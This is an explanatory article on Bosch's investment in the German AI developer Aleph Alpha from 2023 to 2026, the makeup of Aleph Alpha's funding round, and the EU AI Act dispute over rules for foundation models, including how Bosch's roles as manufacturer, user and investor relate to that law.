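# Bosch, the EU AI Act and the investment in Aleph Alpha

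## Bosch, the AI Act and the order of events

Bosch is a German engineering group that makes car parts, household appliances, power tools, heating systems and factory equipment. Robert Bosch founded it in Stuttgart in 1886, and a charitable foundation, the Robert Bosch Stiftung, now owns 94 percent of its share capital. In November 2023 the group's venture capital unit, Bosch Ventures, co-led a funding round for Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg company that developed large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. That same month, EU negotiators were arguing over what the AI Act, the bloc's general law on artificial intelligence, should require of companies that develop such models. In June 2025 Bosch's chief executive, Stefan Hartung, warned that Europe was delaying its AI future with excessive regulation. In January 2026 the Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chains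 Lidl and Kaufland, announced that it planned to buy Bosch's shares in Aleph Alpha.

There are two reasons to be cautious about inferring from this order of events that Bosch invested in an AI developer and then turned against the rules. First, the AI Act has separate rules for AI models and for products that contain AI, and an objection to one set is not evidence of a view on the other. Second, Aleph Alpha, the industry associations and the German government spoke for themselves, and owning part of a company does not mean endorsing its statements.

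### Maker, user, investor

Bosch is so large that almost any technology law affects some part of it. In *Developing forward*, their annual press conference speech, Hartung and Forschner (2026) reported 2025 sales of 91 billion euros, research and development spending of 7.9 billion euros and a workforce of about 412,800. The Mobility business, which supplies carmakers, earns more than 40 percent of its revenue in Europe.

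The group's work on AI began with sensors rather than text. Bosch opened the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence on 1 January 2017 and, according to Bosch's *Research on artificial intelligence*, planned to invest some 300 million euros in it by 2021. The centre concentrated on machine learning, software that finds patterns in data, and applied it to the large amounts of data that sensors generate. Uses included automated driving and predicting when factory machines will need maintenance. By June 2025 some 5,000 people across the group were working on AI, according to *AI that gets things moving* (Hartung and Rueckert, 2025), a speech at the company's press event, Bosch Tech Day.

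Bosch's first role under the AI Act is as a manufacturer. According to Bosch (2025), all its products since 2023 have either contained AI or been manufactured using it. That would include a plain metal part that AI helped to inspect, but the AI Act's product rules concern only AI inside the product. Hartung and Rueckert mentioned examples of such products ranging from an oven that recognises more than 80 dishes and a wall scanner that finds cables behind plaster to driver-assistance systems that tell pedestrians from cars and predict how they will move. The law treats the oven and the driver-assistance systems differently because an error in the car can kill someone, while an error in the oven spoils a meal.

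Bosch also uses models that other companies have developed. In June 2023 its experts were reviewing about 60 possible uses of foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data that can serve many purposes. Bosch's *From research to application* gives the example of a better search tool for an internal company database. When Bosch announced the investment in Aleph Alpha that autumn, it said it was also working on generative AI with Microsoft, Google and AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Hartung said in 2025 that Bosch preferred to build on its partners' large language models instead of developing its own, and used smaller, specialised models of its own for some applications. Rules for the developers of large models therefore affect Bosch mostly indirectly, through what its suppliers must disclose and what they charge.

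Bosch's third role, as an investor in a model developer, was its shortest and has attracted the most speculation. Bosch Ventures invested in Aleph Alpha in the November 2023 funding round and held around six percent in January 2026, according to heise online's *Schwarz Group secures more power at Aleph Alpha*, which took the figure from the magazine *WirtschaftsWoche*. On 28 January 2026, the Schwarz Group (2026) announced that it planned to take over those shares, subject to official approval.

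The AI Act treats these roles differently. The law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026) lists providers, deployers, importers and distributors as the parties to whom the Act applies. A provider puts an AI system or model on the market under its own name, and a deployer uses an AI system in its work. Bosch is a provider when it sells a product that is itself an AI system, and a deployer when its staff work with a chatbot. Holding a minority stake in a company does not make Bosch either one. The stake did give Bosch a financial interest in how the rules for models turned out, which is a reason to look for a statement from Bosch but not a substitute for one.

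### The code of ethics of 2020

On 19 February 2020, fourteen months before the Commission proposed the AI Act, Bosch's then chief executive, Volkmar Denner, presented an AI code of ethics at a company conference in Berlin. Bosch's press release, *AI code of ethics*, said the company was acting "well in advance" of binding EU standards. It also mentioned Bosch's membership of the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which the Commission had appointed to advise it on questions such as AI ethics.

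The code's central commitment is that AI should not make decisions that affect people without a human arbiter. Bosch distinguishes three ways of meeting it:

- Under "human-in-command", the AI is purely a tool, and people decide when and how to use its results.
- Under "human-in-the-loop", the system acts by itself but a person can override it at any moment, as a driver can with a parking assistant.
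- Under "human-on-the-loop", engineers fix the parameters during development and the system then decides alone. An emergency brake works this way, because there is no time to ask anybody.

The last arrangement stretches the principle a good deal. Nobody arbitrates while the system decides whether to brake, so human control consists of the design beforehand and a check afterwards. Bosch's descriptions of that check differ. According to the press release, engineers test whether the system stayed within its parameters, while *In brief*, Bosch's summary of the code, describes a way for the people affected to appeal for review. The check by engineers is more plausible for a brake.

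The remaining commitments are broader. Bosch wants its AI products to be safe, robust and explainable, and says their use should not violate the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. It also refers to "red lines", for example that it will not allow an AI to trade off the lives of individuals or groups. Bosch promises to observe legal requirements, and the use of a product must comply with the laws of the country for which Bosch made it. The summary mentions no outside auditor and no penalty for a breach, and Bosch takes no position in either document on how strict a European law should be. Hartung's criticism of regulation five years later therefore breaks no promise in the code, though several of the code's aims, including human control and robustness, resemble duties that the AI Act later imposed.

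### What the AI Act regulates

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sorts AI systems by the harm they could do. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the law, distinguishes four levels of risk. The Act bans practices at the highest level, such as social scoring and emotion recognition in the workplace. Most of its duties apply to the next level, high-risk systems. For limited-risk systems such as chatbots, the main duty is to tell people that they are dealing with AI. The remaining systems, which include most AI systems in use, face few or no obligations.

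An AI system can count as high-risk because of the field it is used in or the product it belongs to. The Act lists sensitive fields, including recruitment, credit scoring and the operation of critical infrastructure. AI is also high-risk if it serves as a safety component of a product for which EU law already requires an outside safety assessment. The Commission's example is robot-assisted surgery. The product rule is more relevant to an engineering company, but Bosch also falls under the first rule if it uses AI to sort job applications.

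Chapter III of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) sets out the duties. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout its life, control the quality of the training data, write technical documentation and make sure that the system keeps logs. It must design the system so that people can oversee it and so that it is appropriately accurate, robust and secure against cyberattacks. The system must undergo a conformity assessment, a formal check that it meets the requirements, before it is sold, and the provider must keep monitoring it afterwards.

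Words like "appropriate" give an engineer little to measure against. Harmonised standards are meant to supply the missing detail. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request, and a company that follows them is presumed to meet the law's requirements. If the standards come late, the legal duty remains, but a manufacturer has no settled way to prove that it has complied.

Cars are a special case that is important for Bosch. The Act exempts vehicles from most of its direct duties if they fall under the EU's type-approval system, in which authorities clear a vehicle type for the market. Instead, it amends the vehicle regulations to require the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes future technical rules for AI safety components in vehicles. Those requirements may well eventually apply to automated driving systems through vehicle law.

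None of this depends on who developed a language model or how. The Act deals with that in a separate chapter on "general-purpose AI models", the legal term for what negotiators in 2023 mostly called foundation models. In the online edition *Explore the EU AI Act*, the chapter has six articles, which cover classification, the obligations of all providers, the additional obligations for models with "systemic risk", and codes of practice. Every provider must document its model, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. The rules are somewhat lighter for open-source models. The additional obligations apply to providers of the most capable models, who must test them for serious dangers, reduce those dangers and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

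So there are two disputes, one over models and one over products. The dispute over models peaked in November 2023 and was about whether developers such as Aleph Alpha or OpenAI should have binding duties or only codes of conduct. The dispute over products, which was still going on in 2025, is about standards, paperwork and deadlines for manufacturers and operators of high-risk systems. A company can want light rules in one dispute and accept strict rules in the other without contradicting itself.

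Bosch had commercial reasons to do something of the kind. The model chapter obliges developers to give technical information to companies that build a model into their own systems; EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's agency for safety at work, lists the annex that specifies this information. A manufacturer that buys in its language models benefits from that duty because it needs the information for its own compliance, while an investor in a small model developer helps pay for providing it. From late 2023 Bosch was both. This is an inference from Bosch's business, and it shows only that the company had interests on both sides of the duty.

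### How the law came about, and when

A law like the AI Act begins with a proposal from the Commission, the EU's executive. The European Parliament and the Council, where the governments of the member states sit, each work out a position. Delegations from both then negotiate a common text with the Commission behind closed doors, in meetings called the trilogue. The resulting agreement is informal, and Parliament and the Council still have to vote on it. According to European Sources Online, the Council adopted its position on the AI Act on 6 December 2022, the informal agreement followed a year later, and Parliament voted in March 2024 and the Council in May.

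The procedure lets a national government influence the text late in the negotiations. The country that negotiates for the Council needs the support of enough governments to pass the final text, so a few large ones can reopen a point that seemed close to settled. Companies do not take part in trilogues. They can lobby governments and members of Parliament or make public statements, but only public statements reliably leave a record.

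| Date | Event | Rules concerned |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act | Mainly products and uses |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adopts its negotiating position | Both |
| 6 November 2023 | News breaks of the Aleph Alpha funding round | Models, indirectly |
| November 2023 | Germany, France and Italy propose "mandatory self-regulation" in a joint paper | Models |
| 9 December 2023 | Negotiators reach a political agreement | Both |
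| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force | Both |
| 24 June 2025 | Hartung warns of excessive regulation | Mainly products |
| 28 January 2026 | The Schwarz Group announces its plan to buy Bosch's stake | Models, indirectly |

The date of the funding round comes from Bloomberg Law's *Schwarz, Bosch Invest in AI Startup Aleph Alpha* (2023), which relayed a report published the same day in the newspaper *Handelsblatt*. Parliament had adopted its position almost five months earlier, and the political agreement followed about a month later. A round with seven new investors takes more than a week to arrange, so its closeness in time to the joint paper is weak evidence that the two were connected.

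Reuters' *Bosch CEO warns Europe against regulating 'itself to death' on AI* (2025) dates Hartung's warning to Wednesday, 25 June, but the event page by Bosch (2025) and the heading of the speech both give Tuesday, 24 June. The Act's first bans had applied since February of that year, but the duties for high-risk systems did not apply then and still do not. The Council of the European Union's *Timeline* now gives 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those inside products. Hartung was criticising rules that companies were preparing for but had not yet worked under.

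Bosch had public occasions to comment on the AI Act in 2023, when the law was not yet final. It issued its press release on foundation models on 13 June (dated in Silicon Saxony's *Bosch* (2023)), one day before Parliament adopted its position. The release covers patents, training courses and sales targets and does not mention regulation. Bosch devoted that year's Tech Day, on 13 July, to hydrogen (Bosch, 2023). *Growing with hydrogen* (Hartung and Heyn, 2023), the text of the speech, does not mention AI or AI rules, and its complaints about the EU concern hydrogen regulation.

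## The investment in Aleph Alpha, 2023 to 2026

Aleph Alpha was young and very small when Bosch Ventures bought into it. Veterans of Apple and the consulting firm Deloitte founded the company in Heidelberg in 2019, according to *This German startup is Europe’s best hope for developing AI advancement* (Bergen, 2024). In April 2022 it released Luminous, a model that could handle images and text in five languages. The company wanted to sell to businesses and public authorities, and promised them transparency and compliance with regulation. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, German politicians and investors who wanted a domestic alternative chose Aleph Alpha.

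Aleph Alpha projected sales of 5.9 million euros for 2023 and took in less than 1 million. In November 2023, when it had around 60 employees, its founder and chief executive, Jonas Andrulis, stood beside Germany's economy minister, Robert Habeck, and announced more than 500 million dollars in new money.

This was a Series B round, the stage at which a start-up usually raises money to expand. Bosch Ventures led it together with the companies of the Schwarz Group and the Innovation Park Artificial Intelligence (Ipai), an AI campus in Heilbronn. Aleph Alpha (2023) listed four other new investors, among them the software company SAP and the American computer maker Hewlett Packard Enterprise. According to Bergen's sources, Aleph Alpha had turned down an offer from the American chip maker Intel because it wanted mainly domestic backers.

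### What the 500 million dollars consisted of

Most of the money did not buy shares. Aleph Alpha hinted at this in its announcement, writing that the total included research money from Ipai and "preconsumption licenses", meaning software licences that investors committed to in advance, but it gave no amounts. According to Bloomberg Law, *Handelsblatt* reported the same day that a large part of the sum was a commitment from the Heilbronn park. Bosch wrote in its release only that Aleph Alpha would receive more than 500 million dollars in funding.

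In June 2024 the German journalist Thomas Knüwer reported, citing a source with access to the term sheet, that investors had paid about 100 million dollars for about 20 percent of Aleph Alpha's shares. The company declined to comment at first, according to The Decoder's *German AI startup Aleph Alpha breaks down $500 million investment package* (2024). A month later it released a breakdown of the investment package, which totaled 470 million euros. The company said this had been worth more than 500 million dollars on the day of signing.

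| Kind of money | Amount | Share of total | What the giver gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity | €110 million | 23% | Shares in Aleph Alpha |
| Research funding | €300 million | 64% | Research, but no shares |
| Order commitments | €60 million | 13% | Software and services |

Only the equity is an investment in the usual sense. Shareholders own part of the company, so they gain if it grows and lose their money if it fails. The company can spend what they pay in as it sees fit.

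The research funding went to a separate company, Aleph Alpha Research, which belongs to the non-profit Ipai Foundation. Aleph Alpha holds an exclusive licence to sell the results, so Bosch and the other shareholders could profit from the largest part of the package only through that licence. Bergen describes the 300 million euros as a ten-year grant from the Dieter Schwarz Foundation, which the owner of the Schwarz Group set up. That is an average of 30 million euros a year, a modest budget for a company that was supposed to compete with OpenAI. Mistral, a French developer of language models, raised 385 million euros in a single round one month after Aleph Alpha's announcement.

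Order commitments are future revenue. They are valuable to a start-up with hardly any sales, but Aleph Alpha had to pay for the work needed to fulfil them.

The company did not withdraw the headline figure. It replied that the research money came without conditions and was available only to the research company. The chair of its board, Andre Retterath, told Bergen that the unusual structure made a valuation difficult to calculate. The reply is partly fair, since the parts add up to the headline figure and the original announcement had mentioned them. But most readers would take a "round" to mean a sale of shares, and by that definition the figure was more than four times too high. The Decoder, which had repeated the figure, pointed out that American AI companies also receive contributions in kind, such as computing time, but do not typically count them in a funding round.

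Aleph Alpha's later accounts fit the smaller number. The group's balance sheet, *Konzernbilanz zum 31. Dezember 2025*, shows a capital reserve of 138.5 million euros at the end of 2024, which is what shareholders had paid in beyond the nominal value of their shares. The 110 million euros of equity and the 23 million the company raised in 2021 account for nearly all of it.

How much of this money came from Bosch is not public. Neither Bosch nor Aleph Alpha gave a figure when they announced the round, and the 2024 breakdown does not divide the money by investor. Aleph Alpha's most recent valuation was around half a billion euros, according to *Handelsblatt* as cited in heise online's *Upheaval at Aleph Alpha*. At that valuation, a six percent holding is worth about 30 million euros. Bosch may have paid more or less than that, and it may also have committed to orders. Even so, the investment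 was probably well under one percent of Bosch's annual research and development spending. Bosch co-led the round, but the Schwarz side supplied most of the money.

### Why Bosch invested

Tanja Rueckert, Bosch's chief digital officer and a member of its board of management, gave a political reason for the investment. "Actively developing generative AI will be crucial for Europe's technological sovereignty," she said in Bosch's release. Technological sovereignty here means that Europe should not depend on foreign suppliers for key digital technology. Ingo Ramesohl, managing director of Bosch Ventures, said that generative AI could change many branches of industry and that Bosch Ventures had high hopes for Aleph Alpha's trustworthy and explainable systems.

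Bosch also wanted to use the technology. The two companies planned to develop applications together for Bosch's staff and customers, and hoped the partnership would last. Aleph Alpha's software could run on Bosch's own hardware in its own data centres. This is an advantage for a manufacturer, because a question about an unreleased product or a faulty production line may contain information that the company wants to keep from outsiders.

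But the other partners Bosch named in the release were Microsoft, Google and AWS, the foreign suppliers Europe would depend on if it had no developers of its own. Hartung's stated preference for partners' models also suggests that Bosch did not plan to be "actively developing" AI itself.

A company can buy most of its AI from American suppliers and still want a European one for sensitive work, or as an alternative when it negotiates prices. Andreas Nauerz, a manager in Bosch's digital division, made a similar point in a joint talk with Andrulis in Berlin, which the conference programme, AIDAQ's *Forging Tomorrow's Industry* (2024), dates to 25 September 2024. According to heise online, Nauerz said that Bosch used many standard models, including OpenAI's GPT and Meta's LLaMA, but had quickly reached their limits. He said the models could not handle Bosch's technical terms, and the company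 also had to protect its intellectual property and its digital sovereignty. It was "therefore also" relying on Aleph Alpha.

Nauerz gave an example of the first problem. Asked about "Error 530" in an e-bike battery, a bot suggested a particular brand of screwdriver and clean clothes. The right answer was to switch the e-bike off and on again. Andrulis warned that some future "GPT 17" might make Bosch's inside knowledge available to users worldwide. He was a supplier arguing for his own product, so his warning is not evidence of Bosch's view.

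Bosch's announcement does not mention the AI Act or any other regulation. Rueckert's point about sovereignty could be used to argue for sparing European model developers from strict rules, and others used it that way in the same month, but Bosch did not do so in the announcement.

### What the partnership produced

The best-documented result is a telephone bot. Bosch Service Solutions, the group's customer-service business, runs roadside assistance in North America for a premium car manufacturer it does not name. When a driver calls about a breakdown, the bot answers at once and asks for the caller's name, the chassis number, the location and the problem. It resolves simple cases itself and passes the rest, with the information it collected, to a human agent. Drivers can ask for a person at any time.

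Bosch presented the bot in early 2024 as the partnership's "first fruits" and said it could handle as many as 40 percent of calls without a human. Bosch Service Solutions' *Bosch revolutionizes roadside assistance with AI-based speech processing* puts the share at around 40 percent. It also says that 98 percent of North American drivers were convinced by the experience, but doesn't explain how this was measured. The developer's account, Aleph Alpha's *Use Case*, gives no figures, so the evidence for the bot's success comes from the company that sells the service.

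The two companies appear to have begun working together before the investment, which would mean that Bosch Ventures put money into a supplier that another part of the group already knew. According to Bosch Service Solutions, the bot had been answering calls since 2023, and the funding round took place in November of that year. A bot that understands dialects and sorts breakdowns takes longer than a few weeks to build.

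Aleph Alpha also worked on Bosch's technical documents. The blogger Nils Durner, writing about a joint stage appearance by the two companies, quotes an interview in which Andrulis said the subject had been "handling very particular Bosch data" from manufacturing. Andrulis said the documents were written in almost a different language. Durner notes that Andrulis did not discuss the earlier BoschGPT project in that interview. In the Berlin talk of 2024, Andrulis conceded that more than ten percent of the partner's data was still unreadable for the system. No finished product from this work is on record.

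Set against everything else Bosch was doing with generative AI, this is a small harvest. The number of possible uses that Bosch was looking at grew from about 60 in June 2023 to well over 120 in early 2024 and some 160 by that autumn. The savings that Nauerz reported came from two tools:

- AskBosch, an internal search engine and chatbot with 70,000 users, was expected to save around 84 million euros a year, because it spared customer service about a million calls a month.
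- GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant from a Microsoft subsidiary, was saving 37.5 million euros a year. Some 6,000 of Bosch's roughly 50,000 developers used it.

Neither Bosch's release nor the heise report credits Aleph Alpha with either tool. The figures are Bosch's own estimates. Bosch may not have publicised every internal project, so Aleph Alpha may have contributed more than is publicly known. The public evidence suggests that Aleph Alpha was a specialist supplier among several larger ones.

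### From language models to the sale of the stake

By the time of the Berlin talk, Aleph Alpha had stopped trying to outdo OpenAI or Meta, the effort that had made it famous, though it would go on developing models. In late August 2024 it announced a new strategy built around PhariaAI, software that helps companies and authorities use language models, whether Aleph Alpha's or a competitor's. "Just having an European LLM is not sufficient as a business model," Andrulis told Bergen. The state government of Baden-Württemberg, an early customer, ran one part of its system on Aleph Alpha's model and another on Mistral's.

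This brought Aleph Alpha close to Bosch's own practice of combining models from different developers. It also weakened Rueckert's 2023 argument. Bosch had backed Aleph Alpha as a European developer of generative AI, but within ten months developing it was no longer the centre of Aleph Alpha's business.

The new strategy brought in revenue, though less in total than the company had hoped. Aleph Alpha had told investors to expect 20 million euros for 2024 and 70 million for 2025. Its group accounts show 31.0 million and 41.5 million. The loss grew from 2.1 million euros to 34.1 million in the same period, mainly because staff costs more than doubled. The accounts do not separate out the investors' order commitments, so it is unclear how much of the revenue came from customers with no stake in the company.

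Andrulis stepped down as chief executive in October 2025. One of his two successors, Reto Spörri, had been a manager at the Schwarz Group and, according to *Handelsblatt*, continued to draw a salary from it. The other, Ilhan Scheer, came from the consulting firm Accenture. Industry observers took the change as a sign of Schwarz's growing influence.

Bosch was still a shareholder at this point, with six percent. Schwarz held just under 14 percent in mid-January 2026, and Andrulis remained the largest shareholder with 28 percent. Bosch's position was stronger than the size of its stake alone would make it. heise online, again citing *WirtschaftsWoche*, reported that Bosch and Schwarz had received special rights when they invested, which gave them a veto on certain issues. It is not known which issues the veto covered. A minority investor's veto typically protects it against decisions such as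 a sale of the company or the issue of new shares. There is no evidence that Bosch used its rights to influence what Aleph Alpha said about regulation.

The Schwarz Group did not disclose the price when it announced the purchase of Bosch's shares that month. The announcement quotes two Schwarz managers on the need for strong German AI companies but nobody from Bosch, whose reason for selling is not on record. It is unclear whether the sale has closed.

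Buyer and seller were also linked through Gerd Chrzanowski, who runs the Schwarz Group and was until 31 March 2026 a partner in Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand KG, the trust that holds most of the voting rights in Bosch. According to Bosch, Chrzanowski left because the two groups' businesses increasingly overlapped and both sides wanted to avoid conflicts of interest. Bosch's statement did not mention Aleph Alpha. The overlap may have contributed to the sale, as may the founder's departure, the mounting losses or the usual practice of venture funds to sell their investments, but nothing connects the sale to the AI Act.

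Three months after the sale announcement, Aleph Alpha and the Canadian AI company Cohere presented a plan to combine. The Schwarz Group committed 500 million euros to Cohere's next funding round, more than the entire 2023 package, according to the joint announcement, *Sovereign AI for the World* (Schwarz Digits, 2026). On 16 September 2026, Cohere announced that the two companies had signed a definitive agreement, still subject to regulatory approval. The companies call the deal a merger, but the combined firm will be called Cohere and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, and a source familiar with the deal described it as a purchase by Cohere (Riehl, 2026, *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*).

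The merger was due to close before the end of 2026, but by early December there was no report that it had closed. dpa-AFX's *Aleph Alpha* (2026) reported that on 3 October the company was still releasing a language model, Kolibri, under its own name. Pforzheimer Zeitung's *Schwarz-Gruppe investiert groß in KI-Start-up Cohere* (2026), published at the end of October, treats the takeover as completed but gives no closing date.

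Selling the shares may not have ended the business relationship. ITPro's *Cohere's Aleph Alpha merger could create a transatlantic sovereign AI powerhouse* still listed Bosch among Aleph Alpha's customers in April 2026. But Bosch's larger commitments were elsewhere. The Munich Eye's *Bosch partners with Microsoft to drive AI integration amid dependency concerns* reports that Bosch had been working closely with Microsoft since the start of the year on AI for its factories. At the Stuttgart-Feuerbach plant, an AI agent now goes through the previous day's production data before the morning meeting, which Bosch says saves shift supervisors up to eight hours a week. Experts warned that German industry was becoming too dependent on American technology companies, the danger Rueckert had cited when Bosch invested in Aleph Alpha.

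## The dispute over foundation models in 2023

When the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it classified AI mainly by use. But the same language model can summarise a novel, sort job applications or answer a driver whose car has broken down, so it was unclear which duties its developer should have.

The member states tried to solve this first. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), the French presidency of the Council wanted some duties to apply to general-purpose AI that customers might use as a high-risk system or build into one, while the Czech presidency that followed wanted all the high-risk duties to apply. The Council eventually left the hard questions to the Commission, according to *Byte by byte*, an investigation by the Brussels lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory.

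In March 2023, after ChatGPT's release, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, the members of the European Parliament in charge of the AI Act, proposed to classify systems like ChatGPT as high-risk if they wrote complex texts without human oversight. Axel Voss, a conservative member, objected that this would cover many activities that were not risky at all. Parliament dropped the idea and wrote a separate article, 28b, for the developers of foundation models.

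### What Article 28b required

The law professor Philipp Hacker explained the draft in *Expert Testimony on Generative AI* (2023), a paper for a hearing of the Bundestag, the German parliament, on 24 May. Developers would have had to:

- work with independent experts to assess and reduce the dangers they could foresee, whether to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, to the environment or to democracy and the rule of law
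- check their training data, particularly for bias
- keep the model suitably reliable, interpretable and secure throughout its life, and have independent experts verify this
- for generative models, tell people that they are dealing with AI, guard against illegal output and publish a summary of the copyrighted training material.

The article covered all foundation models, whatever their use and however small the developer. Hacker thought this amounted to treating them all as high-risk. A developer would have to assess dangers that might never arise, while the company that used the model could examine the real ones. Hacker wanted to tie risk assessment to specific uses, keep some minimum standards for all models and give companies further down the value chain a right to information.

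Bitkom (2023), the German digital industry association, used skin colour to illustrate the problem. Skin colour matters when a system screens for skin cancer, because it affects the risk, but it must play no part in choosing between job applicants. The developer of a model that can do both cannot say in advance which rule to follow.

Jascha Bareis argued in *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) that the model itself should be regulated, because a bias or security gap in a foundation model can spread to all the applications that other companies build on it. Bitkom's example does not rebut this argument, since a security gap is a fault in both a cancer scanner and recruitment software. The model's developer is usually best placed to repair it.

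### The tiers, the deadlock and the joint paper

By October 2023 negotiators were discussing a compromise that would base developers' duties on how capable their models were. Developers of "very capable" models would have to reduce risks and submit to regular checks by outside auditors. The Future Society, a think tank, estimated that about ten providers would fall into the top tier. The five that Corporate Europe Observatory names are all American. The compromise would probably have spared a company of Aleph Alpha's size the heaviest duties.

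Negotiations broke down on 10 November, when Germany, France and Italy refused to accept binding rules for foundation models and Parliament's negotiators walked out. European elections were due the following year, so a long delay could have prevented the whole AI Act from passing.

The three governments set out their alternative in a joint paper later that month. According to Reuters' *Exclusive-Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation*, they argued that the risks lie in the application of AI and not in the technology. They supported "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would write model cards, documents that explain how a model works, what it can do and where its limits are. A governance body could help draw up guidelines and check the cards. The code would carry no sanctions at first, but governments could introduce them later if developers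 broke it.

Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, said that Europe had to regulate applications if it wanted to compete at the top level in AI. Franziska Brantner, a state secretary in the economy ministry, told Reuters that the proposal balanced opportunities and risks in an area not yet defined legally or technologically.

Bareis objected that nobody outside the companies would check whether they kept their promises, and asked how a rule could be mandatory without a sanction. The first objection is a little too strong, since the paper provided for a body that could check the model cards, but the governments did not commit to creating one. On 28 November a group of AI experts warned the German government in a letter that an Act without rules for foundation models would be a "historic failure".

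A compromise was already emerging. On 30 November the German AI Association (2023), which represents AI companies, welcomed efforts to reconcile the two camps and mentioned a compromise proposal from the Commission. A week later Hacker told journalists at a Science Media Center (2023) briefing that negotiators seemed to have agreed on rules for foundation models, probably based on a 28 November proposal from Spain, which then held the Council presidency.

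### What the negotiators adopted in December

The final deal took 36 hours of talks. It kept binding duties for developers, which the three governments had opposed, but reserved the demanding ones for a few models.

| | Parliament's draft | Joint paper | Final AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding | Codes of conduct, no sanctions at first | Binding |
| Documentation | Technical documentation and instructions | Model cards | Technical documentation and information for companies that use the model |
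| Copyright | Summary of protected training material | None reported | Summary of training data and a copyright policy |
| Risk assessment | All foundation models | None reported | Only models with systemic risk |

The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Computing power is easy to measure, and a developer can estimate it before training begins, but it is a rough guide to danger because a smaller model can also do harm. In March 2024, Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) wrote that OpenAI's GPT-4 was the only system in the world above the threshold.

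The group called the result a major victory for the big technology companies because negotiators had deleted most of the binding duties in Parliament's draft, including checks on fundamental rights. That fairly describes how the text changed after June. But Berlin, Paris and Rome did not get the main demand of their joint paper. The law itself sets out the developers' duties, and it subjects the most capable models to the kind of risk assessment that the three governments had wanted to leave to codes.

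### Aleph Alpha's part

Half a year before Bosch's investment, Jonas Andrulis submitted a written statement, *Schriftliche Stellungnahme von Jonas Andrulis*, for the same Bundestag hearing as Hacker. He asked how a small company was supposed to prove that it had identified and reduced risks to democracy or the environment. He argued that it would need experts in constitutional law, environmental protection, health and safety, and that nobody could predict the cost. Aleph Alpha had raised 28 million euros by then, roughly a thousandth of OpenAI's funding by his estimate.

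Andrulis also complained that the draft was doing damage before it became law. It contained many undefined legal terms, and customers were already bringing the expected rules into contract negotiations. Andrulis wrote that rich foreign companies were calling for strict regulation because they had armies of lawyers to deal with it. This claim is hard to reconcile with documents from the negotiations, in which Corporate Europe Observatory found that Google and Microsoft were asking governments to weaken the same article and wanted to remove the duty to disclose copyrighted training material.

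In one passage, however, Andrulis wrote that companies using generative AI in high-risk areas need transparency about the provider's methods and control over the environment in which the model runs. Without these, nobody could expect them to use it responsibly. Andrulis was describing a selling point of Aleph Alpha's own software, but also conceding that users depend on what developers tell them.

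Aleph Alpha entered the Bundestag's lobby register on 17 August 2023 and named the AI Act among its interests, according to Lobbyregister's *Aleph Alpha GmbH* (2023). A later version of the entry, *Aleph Alpha GmbH* (2025), shows that the company declared spending of between 30,001 and 40,000 euros and about a third of a full-time post for 2023. It had good access to the government despite spending so little. Lobby watchdogs counted 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz, Wissing and the economy minister, Robert Habeck. Andrulis was also a guest at the cabinet's retreat in Meseberg in August.

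On 12 December Aleph Alpha (2023) "moderately" welcomed the final deal, saying that late changes would probably prevent overregulation in certain areas but that undefined terms still left smaller providers with legal uncertainty. In January Andrulis called earlier drafts "much worse" but still expected hefty compliance costs, according to *EU's AI Act is 'not horrible,' Aleph Alpha CEO says* (Clark, 2024). Bloomberg Law's *Aleph Alpha CEO Warns Big Tech May Use Dominance to Control AI* (2024) reports that he also said that month that the Act could divert founders' energy from innovation to compliance.

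*Germany's Aleph Alpha to join EU code of practice for AI models* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that in July 2025 Aleph Alpha told the Commission's AI Office it intended to sign the transparency and copyright chapters of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The company left out the chapter on systemic risk because it had stopped developing frontier models.

### The charge of capture

The day before Parliament's vote in March 2024, three watchdog groups accused Aleph Alpha and its French counterpart Mistral of helping to weaken the law. In their press release (Corporate Europe Observatory, 2024), Felix Duffy of the German group LobbyControl said that the government had "willingly opened its doors" to Aleph Alpha and that this access had led to weaker rules. The groups had obtained lobby papers in which the company insisted that the law should regulate applications and not models,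 a position the government then took.

Neither Aleph Alpha nor the government appears to have answered the charge directly. Their defence has to be taken from earlier statements, in which Andrulis argued that small developers could not carry the burden and Brantner argued that the German position served both innovation and safety.

There is good evidence that Aleph Alpha had privileged access, since few companies with annual sales of under a million euros meet the chancellor. It is harder to show that the meetings changed the government's mind. Microsoft had told the Commission in March 2023 that regulation should focus on the risk of applications and not on the technology, so the argument was in circulation well before Aleph Alpha's meetings that summer and autumn. The economy ministry (BMWK) also had its own reasons to want a German developer. In a briefing of 18 April 2023, *KI-Roundtable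 zu großen KI-Modellen*, its officials warned that Germany was becoming dependent on American models and named Aleph Alpha's Luminous as one of the relatively successful German models. Aleph Alpha may have given ministers arguments for a position they were already inclined to take.

### What Bosch said

Bosch does not appear to have said anything publicly in 2023 about what the AI Act should require of foundation-model developers. It did not mention the subject even in its June press release on foundation models.

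That same month about 150 executives, investors and others signed an *Open letter to the representatives of the European Commission*, the Council and Parliament. They warned that under Parliament's version companies "developing and implementing" foundation models would face disproportionate costs and liability. They accepted safety tests and labels for AI-generated content, but wanted the law to state only broad principles and leave the rest to a body of experts. The chief executives of Siemens and of the car-parts makers Schaeffler and Valeo signed, as did Mistral's founders and Hacker. Nobody from Bosch or Aleph Alpha signed, but Aleph Alpha's Andrulis had made much the same argument a month earlier, so a missing signature is weak evidence of a company's views.

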